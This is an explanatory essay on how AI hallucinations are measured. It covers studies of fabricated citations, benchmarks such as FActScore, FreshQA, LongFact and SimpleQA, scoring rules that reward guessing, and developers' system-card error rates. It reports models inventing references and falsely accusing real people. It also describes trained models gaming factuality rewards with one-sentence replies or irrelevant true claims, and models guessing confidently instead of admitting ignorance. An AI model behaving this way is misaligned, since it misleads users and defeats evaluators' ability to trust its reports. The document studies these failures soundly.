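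Models have become good at checking a claim when they are given its source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent New York decisions and claims about them, some true and some subtly altered. The best model classified 97% correctly. The models did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that did not appear in the decision. An AI model wrote the claims, so they may be tidier than the mistakes in a real brief. The result suggests that software could now catch many of the misreadings that Magesh and colleagues found, if someone runs the check and supplies the right decision.

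### Invented references in academic writing

ChatGPT, like Galactica, has invented papers. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, by Walters and Wilder, found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Walters and Wilder asked the two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for each of the 636 references.

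They also checked the details of the references that did exist and found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and substantially correct. They did not check whether each paper supported the sentence that cited it. Citing a source that doesn't support the claim is the most common failure in the legal tools with retrieval.

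Linardon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with reviews of three mental disorders. It invented 35 of 176 references (20%), no better than GPT-4 had done two years earlier, though the topics were different. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The average rate therefore depends heavily on how many obscure topics the researchers include.

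Checks of finished papers give much lower figures. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50, or roughly 1%, of the more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors had chosen whether to use a chatbot, and most who used one presumably removed the invented references they noticed. Like the count of court filings, the figure depends on how well people checked as well as how often the models erred.

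### Search answers and the pages they cite

Bing's summary of the Gap results contradicted its source. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran 1,450 queries, including questions people had typed into Google, through Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges then compared sentences in the answers with the pages those sentences cited.

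"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports two figures, because a search engine can fail by citing a page that does not support its sentence or by citing nothing. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Bing Chat scored 89.5% on the first measure and 58.7% on the second. An engine could raise its first score by citing pages only for sentences with clear support and leaving the rest uncited. Both measures check whether the cited page supports the answer, not whether the page is correct.

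Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search products on a narrower task. They pasted in an extract from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the products gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer.

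These rates look worse than those from 2023, but few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the 2023 judges checked whether a page supported a sentence, not whether the engine had found a particular page. The 2025 test is better evidence about refusals, since ChatGPT never said in 200 attempts that it had not found the article, though it could have.

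## How open-ended answers came to be scored for factual errors

Someone checking an ordinary chat answer, such as a biography or an explanation of an illness, doesn't have the court databases that Dahl and colleagues used or the cited pages that Liu, Zhang and Liang used. Between May 2023 and November 2024, researchers published four main ways to measure factual errors without a source text: FActScore, FreshQA, LongFact with its checker SAFE, and SimpleQA. Each leaves out part of the task to keep it manageable.

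### Splitting a biography into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored biographies one claim at a time. They had found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a verdict on a single sentence would have been too coarse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Ask for a biography.** They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the name. If the model declined, they set that request aside.
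2. **Split the answer into atomic claims**, which they call atomic facts. A language model drafted the list and human annotators corrected it. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims each.
3. **Check each claim against Wikipedia.** Other annotators labelled it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person.
4. **Divide the supported claims by all the claims.** The result is the answer's factual precision, P = S / T, where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it did write.

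In early 2023, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5% for factual precision, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and counting those as zero would have lowered its score to 50.0%. ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the people its training text probably mentioned most to 16% for the rarest, the same pattern as with Galactica's references and the lower-court cases. Precision also fell towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models start with widely repeated facts, such as nationality, and that an early mistake leads to later ones.

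Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so FActScore also introduced an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support each claim. The best variant for each of the three models tested came within two percentage points of the human score. That figure compares overall scores, though, so wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT was the better checker of individual claims, but it often gave less accurate overall scores because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support.

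Min and colleagues used the automatic version of FActScore to score 6,500 biographies, including some written by people. Every model scored well below the human writers. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but it made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer less often. FActScore gives no credit for the extra information.

### A score of 90% with one damaging error

Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted criminal, and a checker splits it into these claims:

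1. Hood is Australian.
2. He is a politician.
3. He became mayor of Hepburn Shire.
4. Hepburn Shire is northwest of Melbourne.
5. He won the post in November 2022.
6. There was a scandal at subsidiaries of Australia's central bank.
7. The scandal was about bribery.
8. It dates from the early 2000s.
9. Hood played a part in it.
10. Hood went to prison for it.

The first nine claims are true and the last is false, so factual precision is 9/10, or 90%. The answer would get the same score if it correctly called Hood the whistleblower but gave the wrong month for his election, because Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every claim has the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists this among the method's basic assumptions. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They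 chose biographies and Wikipedia because those come reasonably close to meeting these two conditions.

Equal weights also make the score easy to inflate. If the chatbot added ten trivial truths about Hood, such as that he is a human being, its precision would rise to 19 / 20, or 95%, even though the false conviction would still be there. In an extreme example from *Core* (2024), a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden writes "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. *Core* proposes to count only claims that are informative and not repeated. This would stop the padding, but Hood's original biography would still score 90%. *VetScore* (2026), a scorer for answers to veterinary questions, gives riskier claims more weight. Unlike equal weights, this requires users to accept somebody's judgment of what is risky.

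Averages over many answers also don't show how errors are distributed across those answers. A model that puts one false claim in every ten-claim biography scores 90%, and so does a model that writes nine accurate biographies and invents the tenth entirely.

### Changing facts and false premises

The people in Min and colleagues' sample had Wikipedia pages, and most facts about a life stay the same. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, which also tests facts that change. Its 600 questions divide evenly into four types. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years, and some have answers that change within a year, such as the name of an actor's latest film. The rest have a false premise, such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" Djokovic was not allowed to play, and a model gets credit only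 if it points out the mistake.

Human graders judged each answer in two ways. In the Relaxed mode, they checked only whether the main answer was right. In the Strict mode, they gave no credit if any statement in the answer was false or out of date. If someone asked who became mayor of Hepburn Shire in November 2022, the ten-claim answer about Hood would pass in the Relaxed mode and fail in the Strict one. An answer with one trivial error would also fail in the Strict mode, so that mode doesn't distinguish damaging errors from harmless ones.

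Vu and colleagues tested models without web search on 26 April 2023. The best overall accuracy was 46.4% in the Relaxed mode and 32.0% in the Strict mode. On questions about fast-changing facts, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the time and ChatGPT 16%. On questions with false premises, ChatGPT got 42.7% right in the Strict mode, while T5 and PaLM, two families of Google models, scored at most 1.6% at any size. Adding Google search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its overall accuracy by 32.6 points in the Relaxed mode and 49.0 in the Strict mode.

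The researchers proposed the gap between the two modes as a measure of hallucination. But they reported that most of the gap for ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from outdated answers and refusals, so it counts ignorance of recent events along with invention. The test also needs regular updates, which the researchers promised, and it leaves out questions whose answers change more than once a week. Because the answer key changes, scores from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

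### Web search in place of Wikipedia, and a reward for coverage

In March 2024, researchers at Google published LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that checks those answers. The prompts in the most often used part of LongFact cover 38 topics, and testers add a request for as many details and examples as possible, as *FactAlign* (2024) describes.

SAFE, like FActScore, starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), it then rewrites each claim to make sense by itself and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, may repeat the search several times, and decides whether the results support the claim. Using Google lets SAFE check claims about subjects without a Wikipedia page, but the process is slow and expensive because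 a long answer can contain hundreds of claims.

LongFact's other addition was a score that also takes account of how much an answer tells the reader. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formulas. Someone first chooses K, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then:

- precision: P = S / T
- recall at K: R = S / K, with a maximum of 1
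- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two

With K = 100, the value *FactAlign* used, Hood's biography has a precision of 90% and a recall of 9%, so its F1@100 is only 16%. An answer with 80 supported claims and 20 false ones would get 80%. The measure gives the answer with 20 false claims a higher score than the biography, which has one, because the longer answer is much more informative. Some readers would agree with that ranking, and others, probably including Hood, would not.

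The result depends heavily on K. With K = 20, Hood's biography gets 60% instead of 16%. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies because it was the median number of claims in a pool of model answers. They found that using different models in the pool could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Recall at K also gives every supported claim equal weight, so ten trivial claims raise it as much as ten essential ones.

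### How much a score depends on the checker

The way an answer is split into claims affects its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the same text can get a different FActScore with a different splitting method, and that the splitter may add claims the text never made or drop false ones that it did. According to *VeriFact* (2025), FActScore produces many incomplete claims because it feeds the model one sentence at a time. For example, a checker can't verify "He went to prison for it" without knowing who "he" is. *DnDScore* (2024) found that supplying the missing context changed which claims passed.

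*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) notes that whole sentences can mix true and false information, while strictly atomic claims often lack context. It therefore uses units of intermediate size, extracted with a later scorer called VeriScore, which picks out only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context. Careful splitting may make this problem small. *VetScore* reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen passages that found faults in 11. Correcting them changed those passages' scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120.

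The choice of evidence makes a larger difference. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with the article for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. When an automatic checker finds no support for a true claim, it gives the claim the same label as a false one, so a source that covers less makes a model look less truthful.

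*FactAlign* had reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two findings are compatible because a correlation shows whether two checkers tend to give high and low counts to the same answers, and it can stay high even if one checker is consistently harsher. *FactAlign* also searched Wikipedia with a program, whereas Amatya and colleagues looked only at the subject's own article.

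To test VeriScore, two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their joint verdict on 84% of claims, and the two people agreed with each other on 78%. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. The untrained model in the study had a measured precision of 35% on biographies. If those two rates held for all its claims, the model's true precision would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This correction is rough because the rates come from 300 claims and exclude those the two people disagreed about.

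These faults matter most when developers use the score as a training target. Amatya and colleagues retrained the same small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with five published methods for making models more factual. Almost none of the apparent gains over the untrained model held up:

- One method had the highest precision on biographies because it had learned to reply with a single short sentence, containing on average 0.4 supported claims.
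- Another method's training reward counted any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of its biographies contained true statements that did not answer the prompt.
- When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length.

The researchers used a small model and trained it less than the original papers did, so the methods might still work at full scale. But the choice of evidence, K and judge moved the scores more than any of the five methods did, as did the treatment of empty answers. The method that had learned to reply in one sentence scored 10% on a set of general questions when the researchers counted answers without claims as zero, and 78% when they left those answers out.

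### Short questions with three possible grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoided these difficulties by giving up long answers. Its test, SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in November 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that does not change, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers kept a question only if a second person, working independently, gave the same answer as the person who wrote it. They also required that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, be wrong. As with TruthfulQA, the low scores are partly a result of this selection.

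A language model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect, because a false statement counts as an error even when it is hedged.

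SimpleQA reports the share of all questions that the model got right, the share it got right among those it attempted, and the harmonic mean of the two, called the F-score. Unlike FActScore, this measure counts questions that the model declined, but it doesn't test answers of ordinary length. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that answer short questions correctly also write accurate long answers. Precision fell towards the end of the biographies in Min and colleagues' study, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy on short answers can stand in for accuracy on long ones.

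SimpleQA quickly became a standard test. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applied the design to Chinese and tested more than 40 models. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reviewed the original questions and found many faults, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A third of all answers were dates, so weakness on dates lowered a model's score disproportionately. The grading also required needlessly exact numbers. A model that put the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The revised key accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

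Haas and colleagues' revision of SimpleQA has 1,000 questions. They removed 809 questions because the source websites had opted out of some uses of their content by AI companies. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, but at one stage Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The two figures may not conflict, because whenever Haas and colleagues had to choose among questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. Good models will be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so a test that keeps only the hardest questions will tend to have a higher share of faulty ones.

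In 2025 the best F-scores on the revised test were 55.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's researchers made the revisions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had also led on the original questions. Models scored almost perfectly when Haas and colleagues let them use tools such as search. SimpleQA therefore measures what a model remembers, and is of little use for judging a chatbot that can look things up.

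### How scoring rewards guessing

SimpleQA's F-score has a loophole, which Wei and colleagues credit Kalai with pointing out. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined questions, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues show that a model which is at least 50% sure of an answer always does better by giving it, but the F-score formula implies an even lower threshold. If the model answers a question it would otherwise have declined, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows on average by 2p, where p is the chance that the answer is right. The expected score rises whenever p is greater than F / 2, where F is the model's score without that answer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right.

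F1@K has the same loophole. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For Hood's biography at K = 100, that threshold is 8%, so a measure meant to reward informative answers also rewards adding claims that the model has good reason to doubt.

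Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about most are even worse, because under ordinary accuracy scoring a guess can never lower the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though perhaps less than it gave a passable answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

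p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a cost of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The effect is easy to see in Wei and colleagues' results from 2024. The last two columns apply the penalties to their figures, in points per 100 questions:

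| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4% | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6% | −81.9 | −262.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2% | −14.5 | −53.7 |

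GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave a false answer to nine questions in ten and Claude 3 Haiku to two in ten. With a penalty of even 1 point for a false answer, every model does worse than a program that always says "I don't know". The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have declined to answer more often if they had been. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions. They also want it in mainstream tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because they expect developers to ignore a separate hallucination test if every other test still rewards guessing.

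The results on the revised SimpleQA support part of this argument. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 23.0% of the questions correctly and its later GPT-5 Mini 17.3%, so the older model ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 73.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 23.1% for GPT-5 Mini.

The same results show that developers don't always follow the incentive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.1%, although both companies faced the same accuracy-based benchmarks. Test scoring may push all models towards guessing, but it can't explain a difference that large. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another pressure, which is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident reply to a doubtful one. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that preference.

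Kalai and colleagues concede that their framework fits long answers poorly. It counts a biography containing any falsehood as wrong, and they say it would be more natural to measure degrees of error. One way to do that is to apply their scoring rule to each claim. At t = 0.9, Hood's biography gains nine points for its true claims and loses nine for the false one, so it scores zero, the same as saying nothing. That seems closer to its worth than 90% does. But the rule penalizes a false claim of a criminal conviction no more than a wrong month, because the same threshold applies to every claim.

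The three grades also largely ignore hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time against 40.2%, so hedging was some indication of error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so a user who distrusted only hedged answers would have missed most of the errors.

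## What developers measured and released, before and after

The companies that build chatbots publish test results for them, often in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safety measures. The reports they wrote after Galactica contain some new tests, as would be expected if the failures of 2022 and 2023 changed what these companies measure. But OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google's parent company owns, were already measuring false or unsupported answers before November 2022.

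### Five systems that developers tested before Galactica

Between December 2021 and September 2022 the three laboratories published papers on five systems and gave a figure for the accuracy of each:

| System | What the figure counts | Figure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) | TruthfulQA answers that were true | 75% | None |
| LaMDA (Google, January 2022) | Replies with factual claims that a known source supports | 73.2% | Google launched Bard on a version of it in 2023 |
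| InstructGPT (OpenAI, March 2022) | Replies that added made-up information to a supplied text | 21% (GPT-3: 41%) | OpenAI had made it the default for business customers in January 2022 |
| GopherCite (DeepMind, March 2022) | Answers that were plausible and that a quotation supported | 80% | None |
| Sparrow (DeepMind, September 2022) | The same, for replies in a conversation | 78% | None |

Each laboratory chose its own questions and its own definition of an error, so the percentages do not rank the systems.

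WebGPT, LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow could all search the web, and their developers mostly scored an answer by comparing it with what the search had found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wrote in *WebGPT* that raters disagree about claims on their own, which may be technical or vague, but agree more often on whether a quoted passage supports them. They believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this because their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They thanked Dario Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual inaccuracy. He presumably did so before he left OpenAI, about two years before Galactica.

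Google's researchers trained LaMDA to write a draft and then look up its own claims. In one example from the paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support, and replaced the claim with the statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arranging, with a link to the source.

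Google's groundedness measure counts only replies that make a claim about the world, so a model cannot raise its score with remarks like "That's a great idea". LaMDA remained far behind crowdworkers who had search tools, and Thoppilan and colleagues warned that a reply can match its source and still be false. When they collected training data, they left out claims about people who are not publicly known, since the model might be speaking as an invented character. This rule could miss claims like ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen.

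GopherCite's developers constrained the model so that, after stating a claim, it could only copy a passage word for word from a page that Google Search had returned. This prevents invented quotations like ChatGPT's in *Varghese*, but the model can still misread a real quotation or quote an unreliable page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) acknowledged that a claim with supporting evidence may still be untrue.

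GopherCite could also abstain. When it answered all of a set of 100 fact-seeking questions, about 80 answers were good and 20 were bad. When it skipped the third of the questions it was least sure about, 90% of its remaining answers were good, or about 60 good answers and 7 bad ones. Abstaining therefore avoided about 13 bad answers but lost about 20 good ones.

InstructGPT had no search tool. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested its faithfulness by counting how often it added information that was not in the text it had been given. Summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up about 9% of the customer prompts sorted by type, while open questions made up 12% and free writing 46%, so the 21% in the table covers a small part of what customers asked for. For other prompts, the researchers relied on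 TruthfulQA, and they conceded that the two tests together captured only "a small part of what is actually meant by truthfulness".

DeepMind's evaluation of Sparrow came closest to the later tests of open-ended answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, pointed out that their 78% figure measured whether evidence supported Sparrow's answers, not whether the answers were true. Some of them therefore used general knowledge and outside sources to check the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that could not search. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, against 44% for the baseline.

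The Sparrow evaluation was an open-world check, published two months before Galactica and eight months before FActScore. It was small, and Sparrow's developers rated its answers themselves. They dropped any answer they were unsure about, which removes obscure claims that a checker can neither confirm nor refute. They did not try to provoke errors, and wrote that anyone who wanted to find wrong answers would have little difficulty.

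### Whether the early scores decided a release

InstructGPT is the only one of the five with good evidence that test results influenced a release. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI described them as better at following users' intentions, more truthful and less toxic. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI made the change because InstructGPT was much less likely than GPT-3 to produce unwanted output, and that reviewers and test customers much preferred it. The hallucination rate was one result among several, and customers could still choose GPT-3, so OpenAI did not consider GPT-3's 41% rate too high for a product it sold.

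DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept", and Geoffrey Irving, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that it was not ready to be deployed. That caution looks sensible beside Meta's release of Galactica two months later. Glaese and colleagues explained that their rules for Sparrow's behaviour needed substantial expansion and refinement before anyone used them in the real world. DeepMind did not tie its caution to an accuracy score.

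Google kept LaMDA from general release for more than a year. Alphabet's chairman later attributed Google's hesitation partly to wrong answers, but Thoppilan and colleagues had not set a minimum groundedness score for LaMDA. Google later promised a "high bar" for Bard's groundedness, also without giving a figure.

### The reports of 2023

OpenAI published its GPT-4 technical report on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on an internal test of factual accuracy that OpenAI had designed to be hard for its models. In a post on safety three weeks later, the company wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. If both figures describe the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%. OpenAI did not publish the questions, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

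The system card that accompanied the report explains part of the gain. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual and used them to help train the reward models, which score a model's answers during its later training. In the April post, OpenAI called this feedback a main source of data for improving accuracy.

ChatGPT's public errors quickly affected OpenAI's work on factuality, but the evidence for this concerns errors reported by ordinary users, not the episodes that made the news. OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training in August 2022, before Galactica. The lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief two weeks before the GPT-4 report came out, and the invented cases did not become national news until May. OpenAI was still refining GPT-4 when the Galactica and Bard errors occurred, but it did not mention them as a reason for the factuality test.

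In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta still measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which the Galactica team had also used. The largest chat version of Llama 2 gave answers that were both true and informative 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the same model before fine-tuning. Galactica scored 26%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, so comparing the two models' scores doesn't show how much Meta improved. TruthfulQA also didn't test whether models invented papers, which was Galactica's best-known failure.

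Anthropic and Google both reported tests that year that separated wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. When Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November, it said the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a large set of difficult factual questions. If asked for the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, for example, a model that answered "I'm not sure" was counted differently from one that named the wrong city. For its Gemini report in December, Google had human checkers look up the answers to fact-seeking questions by hand. Training aimed at factuality cut the share of inaccurate answers from 6.7% to 3.8%. On separate questions that it should not have been able to answer, the model expressed suitable doubt 69% of the time, up from 0%.

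Those tests resemble a chat more closely than most 2022 tests do, because nobody supplied a source text and the tester had to look things up. But Glaese and colleagues had already tested Sparrow this way, and Menick and colleagues had measured the benefits and drawbacks of abstention. In 2023, companies began publishing such results for products that the public could use, though they kept most of the questions private. Anthropic's halving and Google's drop from 6.7% to 3.8% come from different questions and judges, so they do not show which company made more progress.

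### Links and search buttons

Developers also changed their products in 2023, mainly by giving users ways to check answers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot linked to its sources when it launched in February. In March OpenAI announced a browsing tool for ChatGPT that showed its sources. In September Google gave Bard a button that compared an answer with search results. It highlighted a statement in green if Google Search found similar content, and in orange if Search found something different or nothing relevant.

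When OpenAI announced its browsing tool, it wrote that the tool was "motivated by past work" and named WebGPT, GopherCite and LaMDA among others. It did not name any public error. Bing's links cannot have been a response to the errors in Microsoft's demonstration, because the product being demonstrated already included the links.

Bard's button is the change that a public failure is most likely to have caused. Google introduced it seven months after the telescope advertisement, and it let users check an answer with Google Search, as the astronomer Grant Tremblay had done by typing in the question. But Bard already had a simpler button for searching the same topic when it opened to the public in March, and Google's September announcement of the new button did not mention the telescope.

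The button can turn a false sentence green because it looks for similar content, which may not support the sentence. A search for Bard's false claim about the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system might have found the newspaper headline that seemed to say the same thing, and turned the claim green.

Nakano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative partly because of their citations, and that people might rely on them too much. They also worried that training would teach a model to choose references that raters find convincing, even if they do not fairly reflect the evidence. Independent tests of search chatbots and legal research tools later found many citations that did not support the sentences beside them.

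### When the error rate went up

By late 2024 OpenAI's system cards included two short-answer tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA is a private set of questions on publicly available facts about people. Its subject matter is similar to that of the accusations against Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood, but its questions ask for known facts, whereas the prompt about Turley invited the model to name wrongdoers.

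In April 2025 OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more often on PersonQA than o1, an earlier model. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other two follow from them, on the assumption that a model which was neither right nor wrong had declined to answer:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
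| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The table partly supports this. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It evidently guessed on questions that o1 had left unanswered. If each wrong answer lost one point, as in the mildest scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, o1 would score 31 and o3 26. The explanation does not fit o4-mini, which gave more wrong answers than o1 and fewer right ones. OpenAI expected o4-mini to know less because it is a smaller model. The company added that more research was needed to understand the results.

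OpenAI released both models despite their worse scores on PersonQA, its own test, so a better score was not a condition of release. The decision may have been reasonable, since the two models were much better at mathematics and programming.

The o1 baseline in that comparison, a 16% hallucination rate on PersonQA, was lower than the 20% OpenAI had reported four months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. Two models are therefore best compared using figures from the same card.

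### Users' own conversations as the test

In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI began reporting error rates on prompts representative of what people type into ChatGPT. A second model with web access listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them. OpenAI reported that 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it replies, contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for o3. Human checkers agreed with the checking model on 75% of claims, similar to the agreement between people in the study by Amatya and colleagues.

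The error rate rose again with the next model. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported these figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, published in December 2025:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine called the result a drop of roughly 30 to 40%. Wrong claims fell by 47% compared with GPT-5.1, and answers with a major error fell by 34%. Part of that improvement only reversed a rise in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the drops were 27% and 21%.

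The second column is higher because an answer contains several claims. At 1.1% per claim, an answer with seven independent claims has about a 7.5% chance of at least one error. The columns do not count quite the same errors, since only one is limited to major errors.

OpenAI's two cards also give different rates for GPT-5. The GPT-5 card reports major errors in 4.8% of answers, while Aigazine's figure from the later card is 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the checker or the model's settings in between. A reader who compared the first card's 4.8% for GPT-5 with the second card's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 was less accurate.

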